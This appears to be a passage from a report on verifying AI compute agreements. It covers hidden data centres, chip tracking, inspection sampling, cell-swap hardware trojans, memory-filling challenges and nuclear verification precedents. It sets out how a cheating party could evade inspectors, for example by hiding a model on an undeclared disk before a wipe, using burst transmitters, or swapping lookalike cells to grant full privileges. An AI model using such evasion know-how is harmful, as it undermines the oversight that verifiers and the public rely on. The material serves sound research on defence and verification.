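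Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They think the layers that rely on people would be the quickest to set up, since some versions need no new technology. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies can also provide information about places that have no taps or meters.

The layers could reinforce one another at a well-guarded site. In *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposes linking the chips' attestations with tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls. An outsider could then check what software was running and whether anyone had touched the hardware. Aarne thinks companies may already want such a system because it would help them win customers' trust, but notes that governments cannot require it until precise standards exist.

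No law or international agreement appears to require this kind of verification yet. A US executive order temporarily required companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, as Kimpson and colleagues note, and the European Union's AI Act also uses a computing threshold. Neither requires isolated clusters or traffic recorders controlled by an outside verifier. Researchers studying these methods still treat international agreements as a future possibility.

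### Sites that nobody has declared

A verifier cannot rule out forbidden work at hidden data centres by checking declared ones, even if the declared sites are perfectly isolated and used only for permitted work. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking the use of known data centres from showing that no hidden ones exist.

Hidden sites can be small. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100 GPUs need about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use. The same power could supply five GB200 scalable units, which have fewer but much newer GPUs. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each would have 100,000 in total, and better methods for training over slow connections could let them work together. If dividing the work raised the cost by 30 per cent, a government determined to cheat could probably afford it.

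Finding such sites from outside would be difficult. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide had more than 10 megawatts of capacity, and most computing in data centres at the time was not for AI. Shielding cannot hide a site's heat, since nearly all the electricity it uses ends up as heat, but an inspector could not tell from heat alone whether the source was AI, other computing or a factory. Baker and colleagues, as summarised by Ruiloba Portilla (2025) in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability Standards in the Age of AI*, add that inspectors may miss sites that are underground, underwater or disguised, and that satellite images cannot show what a data centre is computing.

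Scher and Thiergart conclude that verifiers should track the chips instead of relying on finding the buildings that house them. Fewer than 20 factories made advanced AI chips when they wrote, so inspectors could count new chips there and follow them to declared sites. This could make it hard to equip a large new secret cluster. It would help less with the millions of chips already sold, which nobody had tracked centrally. For those, a verifier would have to rely on owners' declarations, sales records, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies, and the total would remain somewhat uncertain.

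## Inspecting the equipment inside the perimeter

A prover can also hide a radio transmitter, a spare disk or an altered chip inside an ordinary server at a declared site. Any of these could defeat the taps, meters and shielding that a verifier relies on. Companies that buy servers have a similar problem with their suppliers, so buyers and verifiers use many of the same checks. These range from the least intrusive, done outside the enclosure, to the most thorough, which destroys the hardware.

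### A bug that worked for eight years

In 1976 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began hiding eavesdropping devices in IBM Selectric typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *1984* (2024) puts the number of bugged typewriters at 16. The Americans found them only in 1984, in an NSA project called GUNMAN. The devices had burst transmitters, which store data and send it in short bursts, so a radio sensor detects nothing between bursts.

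A Selectric typewriter prints with a ball that spins and tilts to a different position for each character. According to Hackaday's *Retrotechtacular*, the KGB's devices read the positions of the two arms that moved the ball. The KGB had hidden the sensors inside a metal bar of the chassis, where only an X-ray or complete disassembly could have revealed them. An AI server has far more parts than a typewriter, and many of them store and transmit data in normal operation.

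### From leak test to teardown

The table lists the checks that MIRI considers, from least to most invasive.

| Inspection | What it can find | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak test and visual check | Gaps in the shielding, extra cables, broken seals | Anything inside a closed server | Inspectors' time |
| Opening a server | Undeclared disks, antennas, ultrasonic transmitters | Devices built into ordinary-looking parts | Downtime |
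| X-ray comparison with a known good part | Extra or unusual structures inside a component | Very small changes, and any that the reference part shares | Equipment, and a reference both sides accept |
| Destructive teardown | Nearly any added device, if inspectors have enough time | Some changes to the circuits of a chip | The hardware, at about $4 million per rack |

MIRI expects that inspectors could run the first kind of check on most of a site's pods. Opening a server takes it out of service but can reveal hardware that the owner never declared. A hidden disk is especially useful to a prover, who could copy a forbidden model onto it before the verifier erased the declared memory.

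Electronics buyers already compare parts with known good ones to detect counterfeits, a practice covered by the industry standard SAE AS6171. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would require similar testing. It would also have companies rank components by how critical they are, buy from approved manufacturers, use several suppliers where possible, and pass the same rules on to subcontractors.

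Comparing a part with a reference part shows only whether the two are alike. If the manufacturer is helping the attacker, the reference part may contain the same hidden device. A verifier could reduce this risk by buying reference parts anonymously in several countries. This would expose a device found only in the prover's servers, but not one that the manufacturer builds into every unit. Buildings are even harder to check, because a wall or floor has no standard version to compare it with.

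In a teardown, inspectors may take the hardware to their own laboratory, where they have almost unlimited time. They could limit the cost by choosing parts that are cheap to replace but make good hiding places. MIRI is unsure whether teardowns favour the inspector or the attacker, but its intuition is that they would deter cheating, because an attacker can never be certain what a laboratory would overlook.

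Before a server leaves the site, the prover will want to erase its weights and customer data. Erasure would leave a planted transmitter in place but destroy any evidence of forbidden software. The two sides would therefore need to examine the software on site before the hardware left.

### How many machines to inspect

Inspectors can take apart only a few machines, so they have to draw conclusions from a sample. If a fraction *p* of the units have a flaw and inspectors choose *n* units at random, the chance of finding at least one flaw is

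P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If every inspection of a flawed unit finds the flaw, ten inspections have a 95 per cent chance of finding a flaw only when at least about 26 per cent of the units are flawed. If 5 per cent are flawed, ten inspections have a 40 per cent chance, and inspectors would need 59 to reach 95 per cent.

Inspectors sometimes miss flaws. If each inspection of a flawed unit finds the flaw with probability *d*, the formula becomes P = 1 − (1 − d × p)ⁿ. The table gives the number of inspections needed for a 95 per cent chance of detecting at least one flawed unit.

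| Share of units with a flaw | Every flaw found | Half found | One in ten found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 10 | 22 | 114 |
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 598 |
| 1% | 299 | 598 | 2,995 |

The last two columns assume that inspectors' mistakes are independent. If the prover has designed a device that the inspectors' methods cannot detect, *d* is zero and no number of inspections will find it. The prover can search for such a design by rehearsing inspections on its own machines.

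At $4 million per rack, 59 teardowns would destroy $236 million worth of hardware. Sampling individual servers, at roughly $220,000 each, would cost about the same. If 5 per cent of racks each contain one altered server out of 18, only one server in 360 is altered, and inspectors would need to take apart 1,077 servers.

Random teardowns are very unlikely to find a single well-placed device. If one of the 800 racks at the hypothetical site in the previous section contains a transmitter, tearing down ten at random gives a 1.25 per cent chance of including that rack. A 95 per cent chance would require 760 teardowns, at a cost of about $3 billion.

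The number of devices a prover needs depends on the violation. To train a model secretly across all 100 pods through hidden radios, the prover would need at least one radio in each pod, which means radios in at least 12.5 per cent of the racks. Twenty-three perfect rack inspections would then have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. To get short answers out of a single pod, the prover needs only one transmitter, so the verifier has to rely on shielding and sensors, or on a tip about which rack to open.

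Random selection works only if the prover cannot prepare for it, so MIRI calls for unannounced inspections. The two sides could choose the racks with the coin-flip protocol described earlier, as long as cameras or guards kept the prover from swapping parts between the selection and the inspectors' arrival.

### Chips that look right under a microscope

Chip designers build circuits from standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation. An attacker with access to the design files on their way to the factory could replace a few cells to create a hardware trojan, a hidden malicious function. Inspectors can look for one by grinding away the back of a finished chip, photographing it with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the design.

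Puschner and colleagues tested this method in 2023 on four chips with feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. Electronics For You reports that they found every altered cell on the three chips with larger features, with about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. They missed some changes on the 28-nanometre chip, and it was unclear whether better images would have helped.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same pictures by locating the tiny vertical connections in each cell, which show up as bright dots. They combined up to 50 examples of each cell type to remove blemishes. In the 28-nanometre library, five pairs of cells had identical dot patterns but different functions. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each, and the 65-nanometre library had none. Many of the most similar pairs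 did opposite things, such as one cell passing a signal on unchanged and the other inverting it.

The researchers altered the design of Ibex, a small processor core, to show what an attacker could do with these pairs. Swapping two cells in a 28-nanometre version, or three in a 65-nanometre version, made the processor treat every program as having the highest privileges. The new cells fitted the existing wiring exactly. The researchers did not manufacture the chips, but the dataset already contained pictures of nearly all the cells they used.

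This trojan is crude because anyone who ran a forbidden operation would notice that the operation worked. A trojan that stayed dormant until it received a secret signal would need many more altered cells, which would give inspectors more to find. Dorschel and colleagues' method also found every altered cell in the 2023 test, including those at 28 nanometres. More sensitive microscopy might distinguish some of the identical pairs too, but applying it to a whole chip would be expensive.

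Designers can avoid the lookalike cells with little downside, which helps a company that orders its own chips but is much less useful to a verifier inspecting accelerators that already exist. The researchers also assume that the designer is honest. If the designer adds a backdoor, the finished chip will still match the design files. Baker and colleagues list a related open research problem, which is checking whether a scanned chip matches the code that describes its design.

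Microscopy of this kind destroys the chip, so it cannot show that chips in use are free of tampering. X-ray imaging can leave a chip intact, but Dorschel and colleagues note that the most detailed methods need a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator. None of these experiments used an AI accelerator, which has features far smaller than 28 nanometres.

Cankaya concludes that a verifier should distrust any processor it did not make in its own country, even after an inspection. Inspectors would concentrate on parts without electronics, such as optical splitters. These should be easy to swap, so that either side can send one to a laboratory at short notice. This division of effort is sensible because an altered chip can do much less harm if it has no way to send its data out.

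### Filling the memory

Inspectors who open a server can see its disks and memory modules but not what they contain. A memory challenge tests the contents by requesting data from random locations and timing the responses. If the verifier first has the server fill all its memory with random-looking data, correct and fast responses show that the memory has no room for anything else. Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* describes the first tests of this method for AI hardware.

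The verifier could send the filling data over the network, but a rack has about 500 terabytes of memory and disk space, which would take two to three hours at 400 gigabits per second. Amodo Design instead has the server calculate the data from a short random seed. A cheating prover might then keep a hidden model in memory and calculate the requested data only when asked. To prevent this, the value stored at each location *n* depends on values at other locations:

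L(n) = H(n ‖ L(p₁) ‖ … ‖ L(pₖ))

H is a hash function, p₁ to pₖ are the locations on which *n* depends, and ‖ joins values end to end. A server that has discarded a value has to recalculate other values to get it back. The verifier asks only about values that take at least γ hashes to recalculate and sets a deadline that allows at most *q* hashes. The test is secure if *q* is smaller than γ.

The CPU that Amodo Design tested would need 61 hours to fill 130 gibibytes of memory with such values in one piece, because it would have to calculate about 2,000 times as many values as it stored. Dividing the memory into small chunks made this much faster. The CPU could calculate 40,900 hashes within a 1-millisecond deadline, so the engineers set γ at 65,536. Based on tests with NVIDIA H200 GPUs, they estimate that one GB200 server would need 43 minutes to fill its CPU and GPU memory.

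These values leave little margin, since someone could cheat with a hidden chip only 1.6 times as fast as the CPU. The verifier could widen the margin by shortening the deadline, because reading memory takes only about 100 nanoseconds and a fast network switch adds a few microseconds. With a deadline of 100 microseconds, the hidden chip would have to be 16 times as fast as the CPU.

Disks are much slower to wipe. A 1-terabyte drive with an advertised speed of 4,000 megabytes per second averaged about 160 once its fast cache was full, and took more than an hour and a half to fill. The 15 terabytes in a GB200 server could take over 24 hours, unless the server can write to several drives at once. A weekly wipe would take up 0.4 per cent of a server's time if it covered only memory, and about 14 per cent if it included the disks.

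The verifier can ask many random questions because each one requires few resources. By the sampling formula, 1,000 questions have a 99.996 per cent chance of hitting a hidden file that takes up 1 per cent of the memory. The prover could still hide the file in storage that the questions do not cover, such as an undeclared disk, the memory in a network switch or another server. All the machines that can exchange data therefore have to fill their memory at the same time, or the prover could move the file from one to the next.

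The program that wipes the memory has to leave some of it untouched for its own use. Amodo Design expects this to be less than 1 gibibyte. If each of the 144 servers in a scalable unit kept a full gibibyte, together they could store about 155 gigabytes, enough for two copies of a 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter.

The timing should also reveal whether a server is fetching its answers from a neighbour. According to Cankaya, a request to another server's memory adds 1 to 2 microseconds, about ten times the random variation on a well-tuned connection. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell two servers' memories apart this way. Most earlier methods needed a probe very close to the memory, and one probe per server would be expensive.

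The tests are at an early stage. Amodo Design ran the method on a Raspberry Pi 5, overwriting more than 1,900 megabytes of its 2 gigabytes of memory and all of an attached disk. The company has not yet wiped a GB200 server or published timings for the question phase. It also corrected its first results, which had left out part of the security requirement.

A memory challenge does not show what the accelerators are calculating. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes a test of the computing circuits, in which a GPU has to multiply large matrices A and B. The verifier can check the product C by choosing a random vector r and comparing A(Br) with Cr. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, one check takes about 300 million multiplications, compared with a trillion for the full product by the ordinary method. But rounding can make a correct answer fail the check,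 so a practical version may have to use whole-number arithmetic.

### Guards between inspections

An inspection shows a server's condition only at the time of the inspection. For the result to stay valid, the verifier has to know who touches the server afterwards, which is one reason for the visitor records described earlier. Cankaya also proposes continuously monitoring the site's outer boundary and the cables of the verifier's own equipment. The verifier's radio and sound sensors would send it only an alarm, so that they could not be used for spying.

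Mixed guard teams, whose members watch each other, make it harder for either side to bribe or plant a guard, but they need a lot of people. A two-person post staffed day and night takes 336 hours of work a week, so it needs at least nine people working 40-hour weeks. A site with several entrances would need a few dozen guards in addition to the inspectors.

Guards who arrive after construction cannot rule out earlier tampering. An attacker might tamper with hardware at the factory, during transport or during installation. Cankaya says a complete design has to secure each of these stages but does not yet describe how. Another advantage of new sites is that a verifier could watch the construction and check equipment as it arrives.

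### What nuclear inspectors learned about electronics

Since around 1990, arms control researchers have worked on information barriers, devices that check a nuclear warhead's radiation without showing inspectors the measurement, which would reveal secrets about the design. The CIVET system mentioned earlier was one of the first.

The warhead's owner must be sure that the measuring device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure that it has no hidden switch that produces a false pass. These demands conflict because the inspector may want to examine the device after the measurement, when it has already handled the secrets. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that after about thirty years nobody had demonstrated a system that satisfied both sides. Several prototypes, including one that ran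 Windows XP, were more complicated than necessary.

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) describes the closest precedent. The United States once certified a barrier for use on a classified object in front of Russian visitors, but the visitors could not check the device, so the certification satisfied only the object's owner.

Kütt and Glaser tried to solve the problem by building an information barrier around an Apple IIe. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has only about 4,200 transistors, all of which hobbyists have mapped. It is also unlikely that anyone at the time hid a backdoor for an inspection system that nobody had yet imagined. The device could detect subtle differences between radiation sources in two to three minutes. Glaser and colleagues later proposed storing the secret reference measurement on a punched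 card, because a simple electromechanical reader is easier to check than a memory chip.

Other researchers avoided electronics for the sensitive step. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), Philippe, Goldston and colleagues used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that also protects the secret information without relying on electronics or software.

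Only part of this approach can be used for AI verification. Glass splitters can control where data goes, but re-running a model takes an enormous amount of computing. If a 6502 could perform 10,000 multiplications a second, a model with 70 billion parameters would need about 81 days to produce one token. The Apple IIe only had to compare 12 numbers with 12 others. A 6502 could still compare two hashes, the kind of job Cankaya assigns to small trusted computers.
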